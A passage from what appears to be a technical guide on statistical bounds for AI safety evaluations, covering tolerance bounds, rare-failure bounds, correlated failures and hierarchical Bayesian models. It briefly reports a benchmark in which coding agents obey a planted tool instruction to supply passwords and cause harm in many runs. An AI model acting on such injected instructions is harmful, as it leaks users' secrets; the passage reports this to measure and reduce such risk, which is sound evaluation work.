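All the formulas assume that batch scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Clarkson checks this with another form of the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the best-fitting bell curve, and accepts the assumption if the significance level exceeds 0.05. Version A's batch means pass with a level of about 0.84, but this is weak evidence because five values from a clearly lopsided distribution would usually pass too.

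Without assuming a bell curve, evaluators can make only much weaker claims from the data. If all batches come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the next batch is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has a one-in-six chance of being the lowest. Evaluators can therefore say with 83% probability that the next batch will score above 93, the lowest of the first five scores. To reach 95% with this method, they would need 19 batches. For a tolerance bound, the confidence that 90% of batches will exceed the lowest of five is only 41%. The equivalent B-basis method needs at least 29 specimens, and the A-basis method needs 299. Version A's prediction and tolerance bounds reach 95% only because they assume that scores below 93 follow the bell curve.

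Scores also can't exceed 100. This hardly matters for version A, whose mean is almost three standard deviations of a single run below 100. But for a model with the same scatter and a mean of 99, a bell curve would put 28% of runs above 100. Real scores near 100 bunch up just below it and have a longer tail on the low side, which matters for safety.

A common remedy is to convert each batch's safe share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no ceiling. The analyst calculates the bound on that scale, using the same factors, and converts it back to a share. Version A's batch means become 3.18, 2.59, 3.48, 2.94 and 2.75, with a mean of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

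| Bound | Calculated from scores | Calculated from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Next batch | 91.3 | 89.7 |
| 90% of batches | 89.6 | 85.7 |

(The first log-odds bound is strictly for the score of a typical batch, which differs slightly from the mean score.)

Switching to the log-odds scale barely changes the bound on the average, but it lowers the tolerance bound by almost 4 points. A step of fixed size on that scale covers more percentage points the further the score is from 100, so the curve has a longer tail of bad batches. Version A's five batches fit either scale, so evaluators can't tell from them which tolerance bound is right. They should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both values. If a model fails only a handful of times in total, they should work with the failure counts directly.

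Materials engineers face a similar choice. Edser tested 18 specimens of a carbon-fibre composite from three batches and found a mean tensile strength of 563 megapascals. The B-basis value was 516 megapascals with a bell curve, 508 with a Weibull distribution (which has a longer lower tail), and 499 with a method that assumes less about the distribution's shape. Edser judged the Weibull distribution the best fit, so the bell curve would have given a value that was slightly too high.

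### Whether future batches will be similar

A bound accounts only for the kinds of variation that occurred during testing. If one session in 20 has a serious fault, such as a server that cuts off the model's safety instructions, five batches will miss it 77% of the time. The between-batch variance then won't reflect the fault, and every bound will be too high.

Planned changes cause the same problem. If a new grader lowered scores by 6.6 points, as in Larsen's data, version A's average would fall from 95 to 88.4, below its tolerance bound for 90% of batches. The bound would still be valid for batches scored by the old grader, but it was calculated without data from the new one.

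Evaluators who expect such changes can include them in the test, for example by using a different grader from an agreed list in each batch. This increases the between-batch variance and lowers the bounds, but the bounds then apply to the conditions in which the model will be used. If the conditions will stay fixed, varying them in the test would lower the bounds unnecessarily.

A steady trend also breaks the assumption. Version A's batch means of 96, 93, 97, 95 and 94 show no clear direction. If the same five scores had arrived in the order 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, the formulas would give the same bounds and still put a 95% chance on the next batch scoring above 91.3. But a reader who saw the order would expect about 92 next, and lower scores after that. Plotting the batch means by date takes a minute and can reveal a trend that the bounds don't account for.

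### Three, five and ten batches

The table shows how the bounds would change with the number of batches if the mean stayed at 95 and the standard deviation of the batch means stayed at 1.58.

| Batches of four runs | Long-run mean | Next batch | 90% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Unlimited | 95.0 | 92.4 | 93.0 |

Going from three batches to five raises the tolerance bound by more than 4 points, because the factor falls from 6.16 to 3.41. Adding five more batches raises it by another 1.7 points. The prediction bound levels off sooner, because the next batch would still vary even if the mean were known exactly. With unlimited data, the tolerance bound is above the prediction bound, because it has to hold for only 90% of batches, while the prediction bound has to hold with 95% probability.

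These gains are averages, and the estimated standard deviation will also change as batches come in. Version A's first three batches had means of 96, 93 and 97, with a standard deviation of 2.08. This gave lower bounds of 91.8 for the long-run mean, 88.3 for the next batch and 82.5 for 90% of batches (the tolerance bound). The next two batches scored 95 and 94. Although both were below the average so far, they were close to it, and they raised the tolerance bound by 7 points.

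## Bounding rare failures

Version A's 4,000 responses include 200 failures. A safer model might fail three times in 3,000 responses, or not at all. When failures are this rare, the bounds used for ordinary scores, calculated from a mean and a standard deviation, are too optimistic, so evaluators have to calculate a bound from the number of failures. Because they are now estimating a failure rate, the conservative value is an upper bound.

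### Why the usual formula breaks down

The usual 95% upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed failure rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for n responses. This bound relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If the model never fails during the test, p and the standard error are both 0, so the upper bound is also 0, which implies that the model can't fail, even if the test had only ten prompts.

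The formula also does badly with one or two failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, so that 3,000 responses contain three failures on average. By chance, 5% of such tests will have no failures and another 15% will have only one. One failure gives an upper bound of 0.09%, which is below the true rate, so the bound is too low in about 20% of tests instead of the intended 5%. This happens because a sample with unusually few failures lowers the standard error as well as the estimated rate, which makes the margin added to the estimate too small.

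Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 100% and, for each one, generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, 95% central-limit intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller data sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

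The 92.5% figure is an average over all accuracies, most of which are far from 0% and 100%. A model that truly fails on 2% of questions will have no failures in 100 questions 13% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage is at most 87%. On a real 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found that some central-limit intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

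The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did better. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval never had too little coverage, but the researchers consider it wider than necessary.

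For rare failures, a test set is large enough for central-limit methods only if it contains plenty of failures. Bowyer and colleagues accept these methods for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and argue only that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse there. For version A, the usual formula gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate as the exact method (5.57% against 5.60%). Both treat the 4,000 responses as independent. Allowing for batches matters far more, and raises the bound to 6.5%. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, the formula failed in a fifth of tests, even though there were thousands of responses.

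### The exact binomial bound

If responses are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n responses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses fail. Higher failure rates would make a result this good even less likely, so the data rule them out at 95% confidence. Software computes the solution as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Many programs return a two-sided 95% interval by default, whose upper end is a one-sided 97.5% bound.

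With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 independent responses without a failure, the bound is 0.10%. The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to bound the rate of complications they haven't yet seen, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying method to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

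| Failures in 3,000 responses | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.56% | 0.56% |

The complaint that exact intervals are too wide hardly applies here. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives the same upper bound as the exact method would with one extra safe response, a negligible difference in a test of 3,000. The Wilson bound is lower but slightly too optimistic. If the true rate were just above 0.09%, 6.7% of tests would have no failures, and in each of them the Wilson bound would be below the true rate. The exact bound is therefore the better default for a conservative summary.

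### How much a clean result shows

A test that finds no failures has to be large to show that the failure rate is low. It takes 299 clean responses to bound the rate at 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to sets of harmful prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, bounds the rate at 0.57%, and one on 2,100 prompts bounds it at 0.14%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 313 prompts will find no failures 73.1% of the time.

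Showing that a model has improved is harder still. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A test of 520 prompts would produce no failures 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% of the time at the new one. A result with no failures is therefore only 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true, which is barely evidence for it. The test would need about 4,600 prompts for such a result to be ten times as likely if the claim is true. If the developer instead claims to have halved a rate of 1%, 520 prompts with no failures are about 14 times as likely if the claim is true. Kaur concludes that existing prompt sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

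Better attacks can provide more evidence of safety than longer prompt lists. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of skilled attackers gets a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that get no harmful response, if each had a 0.1% chance of getting one from an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance from a safe one. A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack useful, because an attack that succeeded against 90% of both groups would provide no evidence.

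### When responses are not independent

The bound of 0.10% assumes 3,000 independent responses. If the responses came in 10 batches of 300, those in the same batch may fail together, for example because a server cut off the model's safety instructions for a whole session. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01 between responses in a batch, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99. The 3,000 responses then contain about as much information as 3,000/3.99 = 752 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 0.10% to about 0.40%.

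| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of responses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 1.30 | 2,309 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 3.99 | 752 | 0.40% |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 97 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 26% |

A test with no failures can't show which row applies, because zero failures in all ten batches is consistent with both independent and perfectly correlated responses. Evaluators have to estimate the correlation from other data or assume a value, and they should report it next to the bound.

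The intraclass correlation between responses could be estimated from version A. Its between-batch variance is 2.33 and the total variance of a single response is 475, so the correlation is about 0.005. The earlier figure of 0.78 is much higher because it was for whole runs, which average out most of the noise in single responses. With a correlation of 0.005, the 3,000 clean responses give a bound of about 0.25% on the failure rate.

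But a correlation measured at a 5% failure rate may not apply to a model that almost never fails. Version A's failure rate has a standard deviation between batches of about 1.5 points, or roughly 30% of its 5% mean. If a model with a mean of 0.1% also varied by 30% of its mean, its intraclass correlation would be only about 0.0001 and the bound would stay at 0.10%. A correlation of 0.01 at that failure rate would mean a standard deviation of 0.32 points, three times the mean. Most batches would then have almost no failures and a few would have many. An occasional server fault would produce this pattern, while small changes in the test would produce variation closer to 30% of the mean.

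Failures can also cluster in time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure changes the chance that the next test fails. If a failure is followed by another half the time, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.20% for 3,000 clean tests. If this happens 90% of the time, the bound is about 1%. If failures never stop once they start, 3,000 clean tests in a row are no more informative than one.

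The choice of unit matters for prompts too. Suppose the 3,000 responses came from 15 runs of the same 200 prompts. If the responses are otherwise independent, the bound of 0.10% holds for the average failure rate on those 200 prompts. For new prompts of the same kind, the safe choice is to count 200 independent units, which gives a bound of 1.5%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar check of an AI evaluation method, which produced no false positives. The researchers based their verdict on 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false positive rate. Splitting the same data into 54 finer units lowered the bound to 5.4%.

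### Counts that vary too much for the binomial

When a test does have failures, the batch counts show whether the binomial distribution fits. Version A's five batches of 800 responses had 32, 56, 24, 40 and 48 failures. A binomial distribution with a rate of 5% would give these counts a variance of 800 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 38. Their actual variance is 160, more than four times as large.

The beta-binomial model allows for this extra variation. It gives each batch its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the failures within the batch then follow a binomial distribution with that rate. With mean rate p, m responses per batch and intraclass correlation ρ, the variance of a batch's count is

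m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is the design effect. Setting the formula equal to 160 for version A gives a ρ of 0.004, close to the 0.005 from the earlier variances.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of this model on simulated groups of five related questions. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every size, from 2 groups to 60. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, had too little coverage when there were few groups. However, the simulation favored the Bayesian model, because the researchers fitted it with the same starting assumptions about ρ that they had used to generate the data. Evaluators don't know the right starting assumptions for real batches.

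Those assumptions matter because a few batches contain little information about ρ. Version A's five counts are compatible with any ρ from about 0.0006 to 0.04. Applying the design effect across this range gives bounds from 0.12% to 1.4% for the 3,000 clean responses. With five batches, a Bayesian result will therefore depend heavily on the starting assumption about ρ.

Even if evaluators knew ρ, they would still have to assume how failure rates vary between batches. For 10 clean batches of 300 and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect gives a bound of 0.40%, while solving the beta-binomial model directly gives 0.22%. If instead about a quarter of batches fail at a rate of 1.4% and the rest never fail, ρ is still 0.01, but the bound is 0.36%. The design-effect adjustment is an approximation, but it is cautious in both examples, so it is a reasonable choice when evaluators know little about how failures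 cluster.

### Failing at least once

The bounds so far are for the average failure rate, the share of responses that fail. Someone who can send the same prompt many times needs only one failure, so the chance that a prompt fails at least once may matter more. If each try of prompt i fails independently with probability pᵢ, the probability of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

The average rate doesn't determine this figure. The table compares two ways version A could average a 5% failure rate. In one, every prompt fails 5% of the time. In the other, described earlier, 185 prompts never fail, 10 fail half the time and 5 always fail.

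| Tries per prompt | Every prompt fails 5% of the time | Failures concentrated in 15 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 7.5% |

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. At temperature zero, each model responded to each prompt three times, then 100 times in a second phase. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 responses than with three.

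More tries will almost always leave fewer clean prompts, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time will pass three tries 97% of the time but 100 tries only 37% of the time. This result therefore doesn't mean that the models became less safe with use. The extra responses give a better estimate of how often each prompt fails. Broadwater also warns that the uncertainty estimates may be optimistic, because the method treats repeated responses as independent.

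Broadwater's results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Google's Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. Adding responses that should have been refusals raised Gemma's rate to 19.5% and GPT-OSS's to only 1.7%. Adding gibberish left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. Depending on the definition, Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS.

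*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a safety trap, such as a tool with instructions to supply passwords. Code then checked whether the harm had happened, for instance whether a planted password had reached a server. The researchers ran every task four times with each of 51 combinations of 11 models and five agent programs. They counted a task only if the agent had also completed a harmless version of it in all four attempts, so that an agent couldn't look safe merely by being incompetent.

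A case is one task paired with one combination of model and agent program. The share of cases in which the agent caused harm at least once rose with the number of runs.

| Runs | Share of cases with harm at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% |
| 3 | 53.4% |
| 4 | 55.0% |

The figures for one to three runs are averages over all the ways to choose that many of the four runs. If every case had the same 46% risk of harm on each run, 91% would have had at least one harmful run out of four. The actual share was much lower because most cases gave the same result in all four runs. Pooled across all 11 models, 45% of cases had no harmful runs, 37% had four, and 18% had a mixture.

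Feng and colleagues' main result is the share of tasks on which a model caused harm in at least one of four runs. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm on 20.9% of tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program. Across all the agent programs they tried with this model, it caused harm in 19.1% of single runs and at least once in four runs in 25.4% of cases. An at-least-once figure needs to be reported with the number of runs, because the 20.9% would overstate the risk of a single run and probably understate the risk over 20 runs.

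Cases with no harmful runs aren't necessarily safe, as Feng and colleagues point out. After four clean runs, the upper bound on a single case's failure rate is still 53%. Even in the example with 15 clean runs of each of 200 prompts, the average failure rate is at most 0.10%, but one prompt could fail 18% of the time if the others never did.

Evaluators can bound the at-least-once figure by treating each prompt as one result and recording whether it failed in any of a fixed number of tries. The exact binomial method then applies to prompts instead of responses. If none of the 200 prompts failed in 15 tries, then with 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of prompts of the same kind would fail at least once in 15 tries. This assumes that the 200 prompts are independent draws and that test conditions were typical. If all 15 tries took place in one session, the bound doesn't account for sessions in which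 many prompts fail together.

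## Fitting one model to all the results

Version A's data are unusually tidy, with one model version, one grader, the same 200 prompts in every run and four runs in every batch. Evaluators often have several versions, a grader that changed halfway through and batches with missing responses. Plain averages mix these differences together. A hierarchical model separates them by estimating the effects of prompts, batches, versions and graders at the same time, treating each effect as a draw from a wider population.

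### The equation

Let p be the probability that grader g marks a response safe, when version v gives that response to prompt i in batch b. The model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + version(v) + prompt(i) + batch(b) + grader(g)

The left side is the log-odds of a safe response. On the right, μ is the overall level, and each of the other terms raises or lowers it. The batch terms come from one bell curve and the prompt terms from another. Both curves have a mean of zero, and the analyst estimates their standard deviations separately from the data. The random choice of words needs no term because the statistical model treats each verdict as a weighted coin flip that comes up safe with probability p.

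| Term | What it absorbs | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Lasting differences between model versions | Versions that share batches |
| Prompt | Differences in how hard prompts are to handle safely | Several responses to each prompt |
| Batch | Anything that shifts a whole session | Several batches |
| Grader | Differences in strictness | Responses that more than one grader has judged |

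The last column matters because the software will produce estimates even when the data can't support them. If one grader judged batches 1 to 3 and another judged batches 4 and 5, the data can't distinguish a stricter grader from two bad sessions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, warn that priors (the starting assumptions of a Bayesian analysis) can produce an estimate in such cases but can't replace the missing evidence. Version A has only one grader, so its statistical model has to leave out the grader term. The estimate then describes the AI model and the grader together, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes for graders that are themselves random.

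A new set of grading instructions can count as a new grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested a single grader with 12 versions of its instructions. The share of responses from the model DeepSeek V3 that the grader labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

Analysts can also treat graders as a fixed panel, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) does. Each grader then has a constant offset from the panel's average, and the result applies to that panel only. Treating graders as draws from a population extends the result to untested graders, but estimating how much graders vary requires more than two or three graders.

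Because the terms add up, the equation assumes that a strict grader is equally strict with every version. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by adding interaction terms. A grader-by-model term can show whether a grader favours responses from its own model family, and a grader-by-prompt term can show whether graders disagree more about some prompts than others. The paper's examples all use simulated data.

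### Reading a lower bound from the fit

The usual software doesn't return a single best estimate. It draws thousands of sets of values for all the terms and standard deviations, and sets that fit the data and the priors better come up more often. To get a lower bound, the analyst calculates the quantity of interest for each draw and takes the 5th percentile of the results. What to calculate depends on the question:

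1. For the long-run mean on the same prompts, average the predicted safe rate over the 200 prompts and many simulated batches.
2. For the next batch, simulate one new batch, including the random verdicts.
3. For nearly all future batches, simulate many batches and take the score that 90% of them exceed.
4. For new prompts, replace the 200 estimated prompt terms with fresh draws from their bell curve.

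It's a mistake to set the prompt and batch terms to zero and convert μ back to a percentage, because this gives the safe rate for a typical prompt, which can be much higher than the average across prompts. If the prompt terms have a standard deviation of 3, a model that averages 95% handles the typical prompt safely about 99.7% of the time.

The result is a credible bound, which means something different from the confidence bounds calculated so far. If the model and priors are right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying above it. The same draws give the probability of exceeding a threshold. With the half-Cauchy prior described below, version A's long-run mean has about an 89% probability of exceeding 94.

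### HiBayES

Britain's AI Security Institute has released free software for fitting these models to logs from the Inspect test framework. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on three evaluations, all of which measure ability rather than safety.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domain scores. Simply averaging those scores would also give the midpoint, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that the standard error of such an average isn't reliable. They are right, but two domains are too few for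 any method to estimate how much domains vary, so the hierarchical model's overall interval depends largely on its priors.

Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional standard errors make the domain scores look too certain, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs.

The second evaluation compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on two of them, according to both conventional t-tests and the hierarchical model. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, Claude's interval was 34% to 40% and GPT-4o's was 47% to 53%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Claude's was 75% to 78% and GPT-4o's was 80% to 83%. The intervals show that the gap was larger on DS-1000, which a significance test alone would not show.

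One of the paper's rules is unsafe for conservative summaries. It treats two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. But if the first model's interval is 90 to 100 and the second's is 94 to 96, the first model could still be 5 points worse. The wide interval only means there is too little data on the first model. An equivalence test with a preset margin avoids this problem.

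In the third evaluation, the test with few samples, four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for agents, about ten times per task at each setting. The models solved most tasks either every time or never. Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which allows for extra variation between tasks. The beta-binomial model did better on WAIC, a measure of how well a fitted model should predict new data. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every difficulty level, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

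Luettgau and colleagues conclude that HiBayES is reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their data don't really test this, because the GAIA evaluation had 11,650 attempts and was short of data only for individual tasks. They also didn't report repeated simulations with a known true value, which would have shown how often the intervals contain that value.

Bowyer and colleagues provide better evidence for small samples. In their simulations, Bayesian intervals for grouped questions stayed close to their intended coverage even when the true rates came from a different distribution than the prior assumed. This result concerns the prior on the average rate, but with few batches, the prior on how much batches vary matters more.

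### NIST AI 800-3

In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues tested a generalized linear mixed model, which is a hierarchical model like the one above, with a term for the difficulty of each question. They used simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

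The earlier distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy determines which intervals are valid. NIST compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond.

| Method | Interval for the same questions | Interval for new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with standard deviation/√n | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that accounts for repeated answers | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
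| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

All three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, so the mixed model's advantage is precision. That precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. Keller and colleagues had plenty of data for checking these assumptions because 22 models answered the same questions, but an evaluator with one model version has far less.

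The mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Penguins in a Table (word problems about small tables) and Formal Fallacies (judging whether arguments are valid). On the penguin task, results differed more between questions but were more consistent when the same question was repeated. Formal Fallacies showed the opposite pattern. If these were two categories of harmful request with the same rate of safe responses, the Formal Fallacies pattern would be worse when a user keeps retrying, because more of the prompts would eventually draw an unsafe response.

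Estimates for individual questions can expose faults in a test. In GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. In a safety test, a prompt that every version fails is worth checking because its grading rule may be wrong.

### Shrinkage

A hierarchical model pulls each batch's estimate towards the overall mean. This is called shrinkage. In percentage points, and with equal batches, the estimate is

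overall mean + w × (batch mean − overall mean)

w = between-batch variance/(between-batch variance + within-batch variance/runs in the batch)

Version A's second batch scored 93, two points below the overall mean. With four runs, w = 2.33/(2.33 + 0.17) = 0.93, so the estimate moves from 93 to 93.1. If the batch had only one run, also scoring 93, w would be 0.78 and the estimate would be 93.4. The fewer runs a batch has, the more the model pulls its estimate toward the overall mean.

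Shrinkage improves accuracy on average because extreme scores are usually partly luck. A batch whose only run scored 93 is more likely to be a slightly better session with an unlucky run than a worse session with a lucky one. With version A's variances, shrinkage lowers the average squared error of the batch estimates by 22% when each batch has one run and by 7% when each has four.

This gain is an average over all batches, and estimates for the worst batches become less accurate because they are biased upward. If a batch's true mean is 93, its single-run estimate will average 93.4 over many repetitions. The same bias makes the lower bound for that batch too high.

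| True mean of the batch | How often its 95% lower bound holds (one run) |
|---|---|
| Averaged over all batches | 95% |
| 93 | 88% |
| 90.4 (three standard deviations below the mean) | 60% |

These figures treat the overall mean and the variances as known. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) similarly checks coverage separately at each true value, because coverage can average 95% and still be poor at the extremes.

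Shrinkage can do more harm between model versions. Suppose that several versions average 95, that their true means have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a new version scores 91 in its only batch of four runs. A one-batch score has a variance of 2.5, so w = 1/(1 + 2.5) = 0.29 and the estimate is 93.9. If a training change had broken one of the new version's safeguards, this estimate would hide most of the damage. An evaluator who has to decide whether to release that version should give it a fixed term, which isn't shrunk towards the others, and let the model shrink only the prompts and batches. (How much evidence to borrow from older versions is a separate decision.)

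For version A's long-run mean, shrinkage makes no difference. The batch estimates move towards 95 from both sides, and their average stays at 95.

### The prior on between-batch variance

A Bayesian fit needs a prior for every unknown quantity. With thousands of responses, a reasonable prior on μ hardly matters, but with only three to five batches, the prior on the between-batch standard deviation can determine the bound.

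Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, illustrates the problem using data on admissions test coaching in eight schools. A uniform prior, which treats all values of the between-school standard deviation as equally likely, worked well with all eight schools. With only three of them, it left a long tail of unrealistically large values. A half-Cauchy prior, which favours smaller values but still allows large ones, removed much of this tail. Gelman recommends such a prior when there are fewer than about five groups, with a scale that is "high but not off the scale". He advises against an inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters, a common choice at the time, because the results can depend on how tiny they are.

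The table shows the effect on the lower bound for version A's long-run mean. The calculations use batch means in percentage points and treat the within-batch variance as known. The three-batch column uses only the first three batches, which average 95.3. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve, so it gives large values less probability than a half-Cauchy does.

| Prior on the between-batch standard deviation | Three batches | Five batches |
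|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.475 points | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Half-normal, scale 2 points | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 2 points | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| Uniform | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| No prior (t distribution) | 91.8 | 93.5 |

The three looser priors give results within half a point of each other with five batches, but more than 8 points apart with three. With only three batches, the uniform prior gives a bound too low to be useful.

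The top row is more dangerous because its bound of 94.2 looks reasonable. With a release threshold of 94, version A would pass under this prior and fail under all the others. The prior is so tight that the fitted between-batch standard deviation is about 1.0 points, although the five batches suggest 1.5. Adding two batches doesn't change the bound. An evaluator could end up with this prior by accident by copying HiBayES, whose first two examples use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds for differences between domains. That did little harm to the estimates for single domains, which had hundreds or thousands of answers each. At a score of 95%, however, 0.1 in log-odds is only 0.475 points, so using the same setting for batches would give the result in the top row.

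Statisticians don't agree on a default prior for how much results vary between sessions. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) supports the half-Cauchy, while *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favours a half-normal with a scale of 1. For analyses with few studies, *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) suggests using the scatter within a study to judge what counts as a large value. For a lower bound on safety, the half-Cauchy is the more cautious choice at the same scale, because it gives more probability to wide variation between sessions.

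Evaluators should choose the prior before they see the scores, ideally based on how much batches varied in earlier tests. They should then refit the model with the prior's scale halved, with it doubled, and with a prior of a different shape. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) recommends routinely doing such refits, but its own refits changed one parameter by only 25% and kept the prior's most likely value fixed. Changes this small would not have revealed the difference between the first two rows of the table. If reasonable priors lead to different release decisions, the evaluators need more batches.

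### Checking the fit

Before fitting real data, analysts can repeatedly simulate test results with a known true score, fit the model and count how often its lower bound falls below that score. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) ran 50 such simulations for a hierarchical model of user ratings. All 50 of the 95% intervals contained the true value of 0.625, but the estimate was too low in 45 simulations, with a median of 0.572. The paper attributes this to deliberately wide priors. Underestimating a safety score is cautious, but underestimating a dangerous capability understates the risk. Fifty simulations are also too few to distinguish an interval that works 95% of the time from one that works 99% of the time.

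After fitting, analysts can simulate new data from the model and compare them with the real data. The comparison should cover the features that affect the bound, such as the lowest batch or the number of prompts that fail in every run. If an analyst left the prompt term out of version A's model, simulated runs within a batch would scatter by about 1.5 points. The real runs scatter by 0.82 points, so the mismatch would reveal the missing term.

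Another check is to leave out one batch at a time. Without the second batch, version A's other four batches give a prediction bound of 92.1, and the omitted batch's score of 93 is above it. The bound on the long-run mean, 93.5 with all five batches, falls to 92.7 without the first batch and rises to 94.0 without the second. Hardy and colleagues refitted their model without each benchmark in turn, and also compared its estimates with results on four benchmarks they had not used.

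The computation can also fail, so Luettgau and colleagues run four independent chains of draws and check that they agree. Faster approximations skip this sampling but may understate the tails, which a lower bound depends on. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used such an approximation to analyse refusals, and gives it as part of the reason its interval was narrower than the conventional one.

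### When the full model is worth it

For version A, the full hierarchical model adds little. With a half-Cauchy prior, it gives a bound of 93.5 on the long-run mean, the same bound as from five batch means and a t table. A reader can check the batch-mean calculation by hand in a few minutes, and it needs no prior. The hierarchical model requires choices about priors, distributions and interaction terms, any of which could move the bound past a threshold.

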